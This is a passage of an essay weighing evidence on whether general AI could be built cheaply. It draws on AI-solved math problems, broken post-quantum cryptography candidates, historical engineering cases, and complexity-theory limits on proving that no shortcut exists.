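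Christiano's reasoning about how suddenly AI would advance also bears on cheap routes. If a simple method could produce general AI on a graphics card, a rough version should already do something impressive on one, such as learning a difficult game or a language from far less data than other methods need. Thousands of students and hobbyists own the hardware to notice this. Big companies would also want the method because it would cut their costs, and they already spend heavily on experiments, many of them small, that could uncover it. So anyone who believes in a cheap route has to explain why there have been no partial successes, as well as why no one has built general AI.

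Byrnes replied to this kind of argument in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). He conceded that very profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly when people could have built them years earlier, but he gave examples of some that did, such as Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that nobody had proved since 1859, despite the prospect of fame and a million-dollar prize. In his view, the failures showed that a proof was hard to find, and he wouldn't have been shocked if one turned up the following year.

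Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the mathematician Levent Alpöge found a proof with Anthropic's Claude, and that the communities around Lean, a language for machine-checking proofs, verified it. If this is right, brilliant people with every incentive to find a proof missed one for more than 160 years. But Alpöge says the argument contains far more mathematics than he had imagined it would need. Most of the mathematicians who failed could not have found this proof because the tools for it did not exist, so a failed search in 1900 was very weak evidence that there was no proof.

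Sometimes the tools exist and people still don't use them. In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs of points in a drawing can be exactly one unit apart, and he conjectured that a simple grid is almost the best arrangement. An OpenAI model disproved this in 2026 with methods that number theorists had used for decades, as The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* explains. The mathematician Thomas Bloom listed what a person would have needed to find the solution:

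- serious time to spend on the problem;
- the willingness to bet against Erdős and attempt a disproof;
- the idea of moving the grid into other number systems;
- enough knowledge of a specialized branch of number theory.

Plenty of people met one or two of these conditions, but nobody who met all of them had solved the problem. The Harvard mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood told Scientific American, in *OpenAI announces AI's biggest math breakthrough yet*, that people were probably held back by their belief that the conjecture was true. When researchers share an error like this, many failed attempts are little better as evidence than a few. The error can also reinforce itself, because the more confident a field is that something doesn't exist, the fewer people look for it, and the less evidence their failure to find it provides.

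### Were the right machines available?

For most of the 70 years, AI researchers also lacked computers as fast as the human brain, which by one rough estimate does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations a second. No computer reached that speed until IBM's Roadrunner in 2008, and no single chip did until around 2022, with Nvidia's H100. If a method has to run at the scale of a brain before its abilities become apparent, nobody could have tested it properly in the first 52 of the 70 years.

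Leaving out those years, so that 18 failed years count instead of 70, raises the chance of success in the next ten years under Laplace's rule from 12 percent to 34 percent. Counting only the four years since a single chip became fast enough raises it to 67 percent. A starting credence of 50 percent that no route exists rises to 95 percent after 18 failed years and 83 percent after four, compared with 98.6 percent after 70. These figures still use Laplace's generous assumption about the first year.

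A full test would be expensive even on one rented chip. At 10¹⁵ operations a second, 20 years of a person's life come to about 6 × 10²³ FLOP. That costs about $1.4 million at the rental price and utilization used earlier for the hobbyist's budget. This is far less than the $490 million for Grok 4, but still too much for most academics to spend on a hunch.

Earlier researchers could test ideas on a small scale, so their failures are some evidence that no shortcut exists. A really good learning method might have shown promise on a small problem in 1990. But small tests can mislead, as the history of neural networks shows. According to Sara Hooker's *The Hardware Lottery* (2020), researchers knew how to train networks with several layers by the 1980s, but the processors of the time were badly suited to the work, and most of the field preferred other methods for decades. Then researchers began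 using graphics chips, designed for video games, which do many simple calculations at once. In 2012 a team at Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that learned to recognize cats. A year later, Hooker writes, another team did the same with two processor cores and four graphics chips.

Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea succeeds because it suits the available hardware and software rather than because it is better. Ideas that suit them poorly may never get a fair test. She mentions capsule networks, an alternative design for recognizing images, which depend on operations that standard chips perform slowly. Today's AI chips are built for the arithmetic that current networks need, so researchers have good reasons to stick with similar networks, and companies then order more of the same chips.

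The hardware lottery weakens the argument from failed efforts, but less for some cheap routes than for others. Methods that need an unusual chip have had little testing, but a hobbyist couldn't easily run them either. Methods that run well on an ordinary gaming card have had the hardware advantage since 2012, so researchers have probably searched that area better than any other. Someone who expects general AI on a gaming card therefore can't use the hardware lottery to explain away the last decade of failures, unless the method uses the card in an unusual way.

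### What if somebody found it and kept quiet?

Nobody has announced a cheap route to general AI, but someone could have found one and kept it secret. Governments have kept major discoveries secret before. In the early 1970s, mathematicians at GCHQ, the British intelligence agency, invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people exchange secret messages without first agreeing on a key. Academics reinvented it a few years later, and GCHQ did not reveal its own work until 1997. An AI company might hide a method to keep its lead, and a researcher who thinks general AI is dangerous might hide one to protect people.

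Possible secrecy matters most to people who think the search was very good. Suppose someone starts with a 30 percent credence in a cheap route and thinks researchers had a 95 percent chance of finding it if it existed. The failure to find one lowers their credence to 2 percent. If they also accept a 10 percent chance that a discoverer would have stayed silent, the chance that a discovery would have become known drops to 85.5 percent, and their credence ends up at 6 percent, which is still low but nearly three times as high. For someone who thinks the search had only a 30 percent chance of success, possible silence makes hardly any difference.

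A working general AI would be hard to hide for long, because the owner would have strong reasons to use it and other people would notice what it did. Half an idea is easier to keep secret. If several people each have part of a method and none publishes, nobody can put the parts together, and the search is weaker than one would expect from the number of people searching.

### How good is today's search?

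The best reason to take recent failures seriously is the size of the current effort. When the number of researchers grows quickly, most of the work ever done in the field is recent. If the total amount of work doubles every five years, half of it was done in the last five years, when researchers had fast chips and could read their predecessors' findings. Someone who doubts that a shortcut exists can therefore ignore the decades before 2008 and still cite most of the search as evidence.

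The detection probability depends on how much of this effort goes toward cheap methods that differ from current ones. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander says the leading companies won't risk pursuing new paradigms as long as bigger language models keep getting better. If he is right, the companies with the biggest budgets are searching a fairly small area very thoroughly. Exceptions include researchers who have raised billions for other approaches because they doubt scaling is enough. But many of them still plan to use large machines, and their projects are too young for their lack of success to mean much.

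AI systems are now joining the search, and their record in mathematics suggests they could improve it a lot. They don't get bored, and they can draw on many specialties at once, so they can meet conditions like Bloom's, which few people meet in full. Yudkowsky, quoted by Mowshowitz, expects the methods behind the Riemann proof to work on anything people can definitely test, including ways to make AI better at building AI.

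Learning methods are slower to test than proofs. A computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment, but finding out whether a new learning method scales requires training a model with it, perhaps a large one. It is also hard to say how much an AI system's failure to find a shortcut would prove. OpenAI got its 372 solutions by giving its agents about 4,000 problems, and Hindustan Times notes that the company published no data on which ones they failed to solve. Without that data, outsiders can't estimate how often such a search misses a solution that exists.

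AI systems may also share their users' blind spots, since they learn from what people have written. thezvi reports that in October's mathematics project, OpenAI instructed the model to solve each problem even if it was "open". Somebody still had to choose the problems and insist that they had answers. Karatsuba, similarly, had to hear the question in a seminar before he spent a week on it. If the people directing AI researchers are sure that no shortcut exists, they may never ask them to look for one.

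If AI systems are asked to search for a cheap route and also fail, the argument from failed efforts will become much stronger. Suppose human researchers had an even chance of finding a cheap route if one existed. Their failure would lower a 30 percent credence that one exists to 17.6 percent. If AI systems then searched broadly for ten years, with an independent 80 percent chance of finding an existing route, and failed, the credence would fall to 4.1 percent. No AI search of that kind has yet run long enough to count as a failure.

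## How often do hard goals turn out to have cheap solutions?

It is hard to estimate how well people have searched for a cheap route to general AI, because no comparable data exist for the field. Another approach is to count how often hard goals in other fields turned out to have cheap solutions. The share of past cases with a cheap solution is the base rate, and the set of cases is the reference class. If one in ten hard goals had a cheap solution, one in ten is a reasonable starting credence that a new goal has one, when little else is known about it.

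A base rate requires a count of failures as well as successes. Karatsuba's fast multiplication method is a famous surprise, but nobody has counted the problems on which equally clever students found nothing. Mathematics and cryptography have lists that people drew up before they knew the outcomes, but engineering has few.

### Open problems in mathematics

The largest count comes from OpenAI's October 2026 release, for which the company ran an unreleased model on about 4,000 open problems. IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI published the results it judged significant enough. They fill 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, or about 9 families per 100 problems. According to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the average result took as much computing as roughly three hours of thinking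 by the publicly available ChatGPT Pro.

Much of this work is unverified. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Only 127 of the 372 problems had a Lean proof at release, though about 42 percent of the main results had one by late November, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

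Two smaller searches used problems posed by Paul Erdős. An agent built by Google DeepMind solved 9 of 353, at a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a stricter test. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogs Erdős's problems, picked 68 unsolved ones he considered important and difficult. Five AI models each got one attempt at every problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other four models solved none. Epoch then gave Astra more attempts and bigger budgets, which raised its total to five.

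| Search | Problems tried | Solved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's unreleased model, all published families | about 4,000 | 372 | 9.3% |
| The same model, only problems with a Lean proof at release | about 4,000 | 127 | 3.2% |
| Google DeepMind's agent | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Astra, one attempt at $300 | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| Astra, all attempts | 68 | 5 | 7.4% |

Two of Astra's 68 single attempts succeeded, so the true success rate could plausibly be from about 0.4 to 10 percent. With that much uncertainty, the differences between the smaller searches could easily be due to chance.

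### Why the rates differ

The people who chose the problems had different aims. Bloom looked for hard ones and selected 68, so at least 285 of DeepMind's 353 problems were outside his selection. Epoch AI notes that many Erdős problems never attracted much attention and proved easy once somebody made a modest effort. OpenAI chose its own 4,000 problems. Infobae reports that several mathematicians suspect the model posed some of them itself, because they were very specific or went against what experts believed, and the mathematicians doubt that anyone at the company would have thought of them. If so, the selection may be skewed toward questions the model can answer.

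The release also included famous problems. According to thezvi, a ranking called Proof of Atlas lists 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics as solved by OpenAI. That would be 18 percent of the list, whether or not OpenAI tried them all. But Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his specialty and found only seven notable, one of which had a Lean proof.

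Past effort also matters, because a problem that a hundred specialists have worked on for decades is a better comparison for general AI than one that nobody has tried to solve. A problem labeled "open" may even have been solved already. In October 2025, an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems, but the model had found existing solutions in the literature, according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. Thomas Bloom's Erdős problems website had listed them as "open" because he did not know of a solution.

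The searches also used different standards of success. Epoch counted a problem as solved only if the model produced a working Lean proof within its budget, which can be much harder than finding the argument. OpenAI's disproof of the unit distance conjecture was 18 pages long in ordinary writing, and the later Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. Astra may therefore have found arguments that it could not formalize within its budget. OpenAI's count of 372, by contrast, includes results that no one has checked, and Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* describes the release as a mix of solutions and partial progress.

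A later dispute shows that whether a goal has been met can depend on its exact wording. OpenAI announced in October that it had proved the existence of Yang–Mills theory, part of a problem that carries a million-dollar prize. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* argues that the official problem statement explicitly excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless the solver also establishes further properties.

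These rates depend on the model's ability as well as on the problems. OpenAI's unreleased model may simply be better at mathematics than Astra. A problem that no model can solve today may still have a short solution, so if the solutions found so far are correct, the share of problems that can be solved with little effort is at least the share already solved.

### What did the solutions cost?

Astra's successful attempts cost far less than the search that produced them. The cheapest successful attempt at each of the five problems cost between $47 and $617, and the five together cost less than $1,600. But Epoch could not know in advance which attempts would succeed, so it had to pay for the failures too. In total, it spent over $220,000, or about $44,000 per problem solved.

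OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (August 2026) reports solving ten problems that had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The tokens (the chunks of text by which companies price AI use) needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. OpenAI's announcements seldom include the cost of failures, and Willison (2026) points out that the company did not reveal how many other problems it had tried without success.

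Some problems took far more computing than others. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it spent millions of dollars of computing on the Millennium Prize Problems, seven problems with a prize of $1 million each. OpenAI's best-known success was on one of these, which concerns the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Two mathematicians who had been working on that problem alleged that OpenAI used their ideas and about $15 million of computing. OpenAI denies the allegations, according to Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026).

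None of these figures include the cost of building the model. Three hours of computing was enough only after OpenAI had spent years and billions of dollars on research and training. Before that, a hobbyist could not have bought this kind of search for a few hundred dollars, or for any amount. The results therefore support the narrower conclusion that many problems have solutions that are easy to find with a model that was very expensive to build.

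A billion-dollar model might find a way to train general AI on a home computer. As searching for such methods gets cheaper, it becomes riskier to claim that nobody will find one by a given date.

### When the question is whether a fast method exists

A mathematical problem can be solved with few resources even if the solution doesn't provide an efficient method for doing anything. But a few of the new results concern whether a fast method exists, so they are closer to the question about general AI.

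One example concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a list of logical conditions can all be true together. With n yes-or-no variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which implies that any method's running time must grow exponentially with n. Hundreds of papers relied on it. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both announced that their models had refuted it. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT agreed to examine OpenAI's proof, but warned that their involvement did not certify it. A month later, *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported a simpler refutation.

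If the proofs are right, a widely accepted, 27-year-old claim that no fast method exists is false. But Voss (2026) explains in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture* that Anthropic's method beats trying every combination only for problems with more than 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ variables. The observable universe contains only about 10⁸⁰ atoms, so nobody could ever use the method.

Other results include both faster methods and claimed proofs of limits on how fast a method can be. OpenAI's October release includes a method for multiplying matrices, the main calculation in AI, in which the number of steps grows as n²·²⁵ for n-by-n matrices, down from a previous record of about n²·³⁷. Nobody has found a case where the new method is faster in practice. Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) reports that in November OpenAI claimed a proof that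 no method can improve on the exponent of 2.25. OpenAI and Anthropic also both claimed proofs that certain easily defined calculations have no efficient method. At the same time, OpenAI announced a faster version of the Fourier transform, a calculation that phones and medical scanners use constantly.

These cases are too few, and too clearly chosen for their fame, to estimate a rate from. Some, like the fastest known ways to multiply, also save no computation at practical sizes, so they are weak evidence about general AI on a home computer.

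### Cryptographic systems

Cryptography is a better source of base rates for practical shortcuts. Anyone who proposes a new encryption system is claiming that there is no shortcut for breaking it. Other cryptographers then look for one, and they gain a reputation if they succeed.

In 2016 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST, opened a contest for systems that could withstand attacks by future quantum computers. It accepted 69 candidates for the first round. By 2020 it had narrowed the field to 15, including Rainbow, a system for digital signatures first published in 2005, and SIKE, a system for agreeing on secret keys that used an idea from 2011. Both fell in 2022, and neither attack needed a quantum computer:

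- Ward Beullens described the attack on Rainbow in *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*. His method recovered the secret key for the smallest proposed version in an average of 53 hours.
- Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru broke the smallest proposed version of SIKE in about an hour on a single processor core. Their attack used a theorem that the mathematician Ernst Kani had published in 1997, 14 years before anyone proposed the idea behind SIKE.

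As with the solution to Erdős's unit distance problem, everything needed for the attack on SIKE was already in the literature, but few people knew both relevant fields well enough to connect them. The 11 years in which nobody broke SIKE were therefore weaker evidence of its security than they seemed.

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes* (2023), by Daniel J. Bernstein, reports that 33 of the contest's 69 candidates, or 48 percent, were broken. Bernstein counted a candidate as broken if a known attack put it below the contest's minimum security level. Attacks broke 21 candidates during the first round and 12 of the remaining 48, or 25 percent, later.

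Most of these breaks would not let anyone read messages using a home computer. The contest's minimum security level was so high that an attack could take far less computation than the designers had promised and still be impossible to carry out. Of the 15 candidates that NIST kept in 2020, attackers had defeated three (20 percent) by the end of 2025: Rainbow, SIKE and a signature system called GeMSS. Only the attacks on Rainbow and SIKE (13 percent of the candidates) ran on ordinary computers.

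The 12 remaining systems may also have undiscovered weaknesses. Anthropic has started using AI to look for them, and Willison reports that the company spent $100,000 on tokens for one search. But a cryptographic system must be easy to use for anyone who holds the key, which gives it a structure that attackers can exploit. A field of research isn't guaranteed to have an equivalent of a key that makes its hard problems easy.

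### Aircraft, uranium and fusion

The airplane is a famous example of a hard engineering goal that was achieved cheaply. Samuel Langley, head of the Smithsonian Institution, received $50,000 from the US War Department to build a flying machine and spent about $20,000 more of the Smithsonian's money. His aircraft crashed into the Potomac River in October 1903 and again on December 8. Nine days later, Orville and Wilbur Wright flew at Kitty Hawk. They had spent less than $1,000 on their experiments, not counting their own labor, so Langley's project cost about 70 times as much.

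Langley concentrated on power, and his engine produced about 52 horsepower compared with the Wrights' 12. The Wrights thought control was the main unsolved problem. They practiced on gliders, and when published data on wings proved unreliable, they built a small wind tunnel and measured about 200 wing shapes. These tests were cheap because a small wing in a wind tunnel behaves enough like a full-sized one. The brothers also benefited from decades of work by others on gliders and light engines.

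The Wrights' success shows that a goal can have a route that costs far less than the leading project, but not that cheap projects usually succeed. Many other inventors tried to fly on small budgets, and two of the best, Otto Lilienthal and Percy Pilcher, died in glider crashes. If 200 people try cheaply and only one succeeds, the goal still had a cheap route. Likewise, a cheap route to general AI could exist even if few small laboratories succeed.

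For some other goals, no cheap route has appeared despite huge rewards for finding one. Natural uranium is about 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that most reactors and some bombs need. The rest is almost entirely uranium-238, which is chemically almost identical and about 1 percent heavier. Enriching uranium therefore requires exploiting a tiny difference many times. The wartime gaseous diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, cost around $500 million at the time. It pumped uranium gas through thousands of stages, each of which could raise the ratio of uranium-235 to uranium-238 by at most 0.4 percent.

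Engineers later made enrichment much cheaper. Modern centrifuges use about a fiftieth as much electricity as diffusion, but a useful plant still needs many precisely made machines, and governments restrict the parts and designs. No known physical law rules out a far cheaper method. The theoretical minimum energy needed to separate a kilogram of uranium-235 from natural uranium at room temperature is about 0.02 kilowatt-hours, while producing a kilogram of weapons-grade uranium with centrifuges takes around 10,000 kilowatt-hours. However, every method that has worked so far relies on the small differences between isotopes in mass or in how the atoms absorb light.

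Fusion power faces a more direct obstacle, which is that atomic nuclei repel each other. The fuel in a typical design therefore has to reach over 100 million degrees Celsius. In the 1950s the engineer John Lawson worked out that a reactor also has to keep its fuel dense enough, and hold its heat long enough, to release more energy than it loses. The fuel produces heat throughout its volume but loses it through its surface, so larger machines generally hold heat better. ITER, the international reactor under construction in France, is expected to cost more than €20 billion.

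Hobbyists can produce fusion reactions in a home workshop for a few thousand dollars. Their devices consume far more energy than they release, because most of the particles bounce off each other or hit the walls instead of fusing. Even the National Ignition Facility, which in December 2022 got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from 2.05 megajoules of laser light, drew about 300 megajoules from the grid. Fusing some atoms is cheap, but trying to generate electricity for sale this way has so far been extremely expensive. Similarly, a cheap AI that does a few impressive things could be a long way from general AI.

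In both cases, people can identify something that makes the goal expensive and explain why it affects different designs. Nobody could do that for flight before 1903. An aircraft does need enough power for its weight, but gasoline engines had just become light enough to provide it.

### How often does technology jump?

The *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2020), by the research group AI Impacts, looked for sudden jumps in 38 technological trends rather than picking famous inventions. The trends included ship size, travel speed and the explosive power of bombs. A jump counted as large if one step equaled more than 100 years of progress at the earlier rate. Ten events produced large jumps that the researchers considered robust, and 32 percent of the trends contained at least one. Including smaller and less certain jumps raises the share to 53 percent.

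The researchers warned that 32 percent is at best an upper limit for trends in general, because they had looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Many of the trends also covered centuries. On average, a trend had only about one large jump per thousand years, so even a trend that is likely to jump at some point may be unlikely to do so in any given decade.

The survey measured progress in performance, and a sudden improvement can be enormously expensive. The ten events include the first nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the giant steamship *Great Eastern*. The clearest cheap example is a ceramic superconductor that physicists discovered in 1987. It worked at a much higher temperature than earlier materials, and students could soon make it in school laboratories. The survey is therefore good evidence against being sure that AI can't improve suddenly,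 but much weaker evidence for a cheap route.

### Choosing a reference class

People who argue from examples usually remember the surprising successes. The Wright brothers are well known, for example, but few people remember the inventors whose cheap machines never flew. Anyone who estimates a base rate from memory will therefore tend to overestimate how often hard goals have cheap solutions.

Lists of unsolved problems can have the opposite bias, since they leave out those already solved. Bloom chose his 68 problems from those still open in August 2026 and estimated that AI had already solved three to five of similar quality. Adding those to both the successes and the total would raise Astra's success rate from 3 percent to between 7 and 10 percent, though other models may have solved some of them. Choosing a goal before the outcome is known avoids both biases. According to thezvi, the Riemann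 hypothesis was the problem people had most often named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, and a week before the announced proof, forecasters still expected a solution around 2035. But this is a single success, so it can't provide a base rate.

The most relevant counts put the share of hard goals found to have cheap solutions at roughly 3 to 25 percent. The low figure comes from mathematical problems that AI solved with machine-checked proofs, and the high one from cryptographic systems that survived NIST's first round but were broken later. The 48 percent for all the original candidates is too high for this purpose, because it includes designs that were broken almost as soon as outsiders examined them, whereas people have been looking for ways to build general AI for 70 years. The 32 percent from AI Impacts measures something else. The range depends on a judgment about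 which cases are similar, so it has no statistical guarantee, and the true share could be higher because some solutions remain undiscovered.

General AI resembles the mathematical and cryptographic cases in that a learning method is information, so one good idea could cut costs enormously and anybody could copy it. There is also no accepted explanation of why every possible method would need a giant computer, as there is for why fusion fuel must be hot.

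In other ways, general AI looks more like fusion. It needs many abilities at once and has to run on a machine, whereas a proof settles one question and is free to keep using. The most capable AI systems have come from large projects, while smaller projects have achieved weaker versions of the goal. But that record covers only the methods people have tried, and the money Langley spent trying to fly didn't show that flight was expensive. These similarities to fusion favor the lower half of the range, but going far below it would require evidence specific to AI.

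Someone who starts with 3 percent credence that a cheap route exists and wants to reach 1 percent needs evidence that is about three times as likely if no cheap route exists as if one does. A failed search provides that evidence if it had a 67 percent chance of finding a cheap route, assuming one existed. Someone who starts at 25 percent needs a search with a 97 percent chance. The 70 years of failure in AI can't all count as new evidence, because the hard goals in the reference classes had also resisted years of effort before somebody found a cheap solution. The search for general AI can lower the credence further only to the extent that it was more thorough than those earlier searches.

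## Can it be proved that no cheap route exists?

A proof that no cheap route exists would settle the question, and nobody would have to judge how thoroughly people have searched for one. It would have to cover every possible method, including those nobody has imagined. Computer scientists call this kind of result a lower bound. It shows that every method for a task needs at least a certain amount of some resource. Kolmogorov guessed at a lower bound when he said that nobody could multiply much faster than the school method, and Karatsuba refuted him by finding a faster method.

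Some lower bounds are easy to prove. Suppose a computer has to sort n items and can learn about them only by comparing two at a time. The items can start in n! different orders (n! means 1 × 2 × 3 and so on up to n). Each comparison has two possible results, so k comparisons can distinguish at most 2ᵏ orders. Every such method therefore needs at least log₂(n!) comparisons in the worst case, which is about 18.5 million for a million items. This bound also covers comparison methods nobody has thought of. But a computer can also sort whole numbers of limited length by their digits, without comparing any two of them. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* points out that the number of steps then grows roughly in proportion to n. This doesn't contradict the proof, which applies only to sorting by comparison.

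One could prove that no cheap route exists without completely defining general AI, by finding one exactly defined task that any general AI could do and proving that every way of getting a machine to do it requires a lot of computation. However, mathematicians can prove very little of this kind, even about tasks they can define exactly.

### How much can mathematicians prove?

The standard model for such proofs is the Boolean circuit, a network of gates that works on bits (zeros and ones). Each gate takes in at most two bits and outputs one bit according to a fixed rule, such as "output 1 if both inputs are 1". A gate's output can feed any number of later gates, but no signal loops back. The size of a circuit is its number of gates. A circuit can do anything a computer can do in a limited time with an input of fixed length, including running a trained AI model. A lower bound on circuit size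 would therefore limit how far the computation needed to run a general AI could be reduced.

If the output depends on all n input bits, the circuit needs at least n − 1 gates, for the same reason that a knockout tournament with n players needs n − 1 matches. In 1949 Claude Shannon showed that almost all functions need far more, about 2ⁿ/n gates, because there are 2^(2ⁿ) functions that turn n bits into one bit and far fewer small circuits. For 100 input bits, that is around 10²⁸ gates.

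Shannon's argument shows that hard functions exist but does not identify one. For explicit functions, roughly those that we can specify and efficiently compute or check, the proven lower bounds on the number of gates are tiny. Li and Yang (2021), in *3.1n − o(n) Circuit Lower Bounds for Explicit Functions*, proved that certain explicit functions of n input bits need at least 3.1n − o(n) gates, where o(n) becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. For 100 input bits, the proven minimum is therefore no higher than 310 gates.

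Li and Yang used a technique called gate elimination. The prover fixes one input bit and removes the gates that this makes redundant. If the prover can do this almost n times, removing at least three gates each time, the circuit must have started with at least about 3n gates. It is hard to find a function that stays complicated after so many bits are fixed, and to check every way gates can be connected near the fixed input.

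The record lower bound was 2n in 1965, 2.5n in 1977 and 3n in 1984, and nobody beat 3n for more than 30 years. Rahul Santhanam and Mishra reported a further improvement in 2026, but recent papers disagree about its size. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (Chukhin, Gajulapalli and colleagues, 2026) gives the new bound as 3.5n, while *A (17/7 − o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (Yianni and Allahyar, 2026) gives it as 4n. Gate elimination may not raise the bound much further. *Constructive Separations from Gate Elimination* (2026) notes that one formal version of the technique cannot prove any bound above 5n.

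The gap between proof and belief is especially wide for 3-SAT, the logic problem at the center of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Most computer scientists believe that the number of gates it needs grows faster than any fixed power of n. Proving this would settle the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Yianni and Allahyar raised the proven minimum from n − 1 gates to about 2.4n for one way of encoding a 3-SAT problem as bits.

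Bounds of this size could not rule out a general AI that runs on a home computer. For an input of 17 million bits, or about a million tokens of text, a bound of 4n would require 68 million gates, fewer than a phone's processor has. Even a bound of n², far stronger than anything known, would require about 3 × 10¹⁴ gates, and a gaming graphics card could do that much work in about a second. These figures also cover only the computation needed to run the system. A limit on the computation needed for training would require a separate proof about the work of finding a suitable circuit.

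### Proofs that depend on an assumption

Because the proven limits are so weak, computer scientists usually prove limits that hold only if some unproved assumption is true. The Exponential Time Hypothesis was one of the most popular of these assumptions, but AI models apparently refuted it in October 2026. The computer scientist Daniel Lokshtanov said that about 50 of his papers might become irrelevant or need another look, according to NDTV's *AI May Have Disproved A 27-Year-Old Computer Science Theory*.

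The damage may be smaller than that suggests. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) show that many of the old results survive in a slightly weaker form under the Satisfiability Hypothesis, an assumption from 1990. Under this hypothesis, no method can solve the general form of 3-SAT in a time that grows as 2 to the power L^c, where L is the length of the problem and c is any fixed number below 1. The new algorithms are not fast enough to refute this. Brunner and colleagues also discuss which weaker assumptions could replace the hypothesis if it fails too.

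Faster algorithms can sometimes help prove lower bounds. Chukhin and colleagues report that the new 3-SAT method, combined with known theorems, gives the first lower bound that grows faster than n for a very broad class of hard problems. The bound is on the order of n√(log n), which exceeds n by only a slowly growing factor.

Someone might one day prove that general AI requires a lot of computation if the Satisfiability Hypothesis is true. That would be a major result, but it would justify confidence in the conclusion only as far as one is confident in the hypothesis or has other evidence for the conclusion.

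### Chaitin's theorem

In the 1970s the mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed that it can be impossible to prove that no shortcut exists, even when none does. His theorem concerns the shortest program that prints a given string of bits. A string of a million zeros can be printed by a very short program, while a typical string of coin tosses has no program much shorter than the string itself.

Take any formal system, meaning a set of axioms and rules of proof that a computer can apply, and suppose that it proves no false statements about program length. Chaitin's theorem says that there is some number L such that the system cannot prove of any particular string that it needs a program longer than L bits. The proof goes like this:

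1. Write a program that goes through all possible proofs in the system, one after another.
2. Have it stop at the first proof that some particular string needs a program longer than L bits, and print that string.
3. Suppose the program takes 10,000 bits, plus the bits needed to write down L. If L is 20,000, that takes another 15 bits, for a total of 10,015.
4. If the program ever stopped, it would have printed, with 10,015 bits, a string that supposedly needs more than 20,000. This is a contradiction, so no such proof exists.

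A cheap route to general AI is a little like a short program for a given task. Someone who finds one can show it to others, but it may be impossible to prove that none exists. The analogy is imperfect because Chaitin's theorem is about the length of programs and ignores how long they take to run. People can sometimes prove limits on running time, as the sorting example shows. The theorem also concerns programs that print one exact string, whereas many different programs could count as general AI.

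The theorem doesn't make shortcuts likely, either. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in 1,000 strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string. Someone who tosses a coin a million times can be 99.9 percent sure that the result has no such program, even though they can't prove it. So near-certainty that something doesn't exist can be reasonable without a proof. But the confidence in the coin example comes from picking the string at random, so it doesn't carry over to general AI, which nobody picked at random from all possible tasks.

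### No free lunch

The "no free lunch" theorems have the same limitation. David Wolpert published the version for learning in 1996 and, with William Macready, a version for search methods in 1997. In the learning version, every learning method does equally well on unseen cases when its results are averaged over all possible patterns, with each pattern counted equally.

Suppose a learner has to answer yes or no for eight possible inputs and has seen the correct answers for six of them. The other two answers could be yes-yes, yes-no, no-yes or no-no. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both right in one of these four cases, one right in two cases, and neither right in one, so its average score is 50 percent. Even if all six known answers are yes, predicting no for the other two does as well on average as predicting yes.

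These theorems don't rule out a general learning method, though people sometimes cite them to argue that one is impossible. They average over all patterns with equal weight, and by Shannon's count almost all patterns are far too irregular for any circuit of practical size to reproduce. The real world is much more orderly. In a photograph, for example, neighboring points usually have similar colors, and a learning method that assumes this will do better than one that doesn't.

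The theorems give every learner the same average performance, so they can't rule out a general learner that needs few resources without also ruling out one that needs many, along with the human brain. They do show that no method can learn without assumptions about which patterns are likely, so anyone who proposes a simple learning algorithm should be able to explain what it assumes. But they don't show how hard it is to choose good assumptions.

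### Is human behavior too hard to learn?

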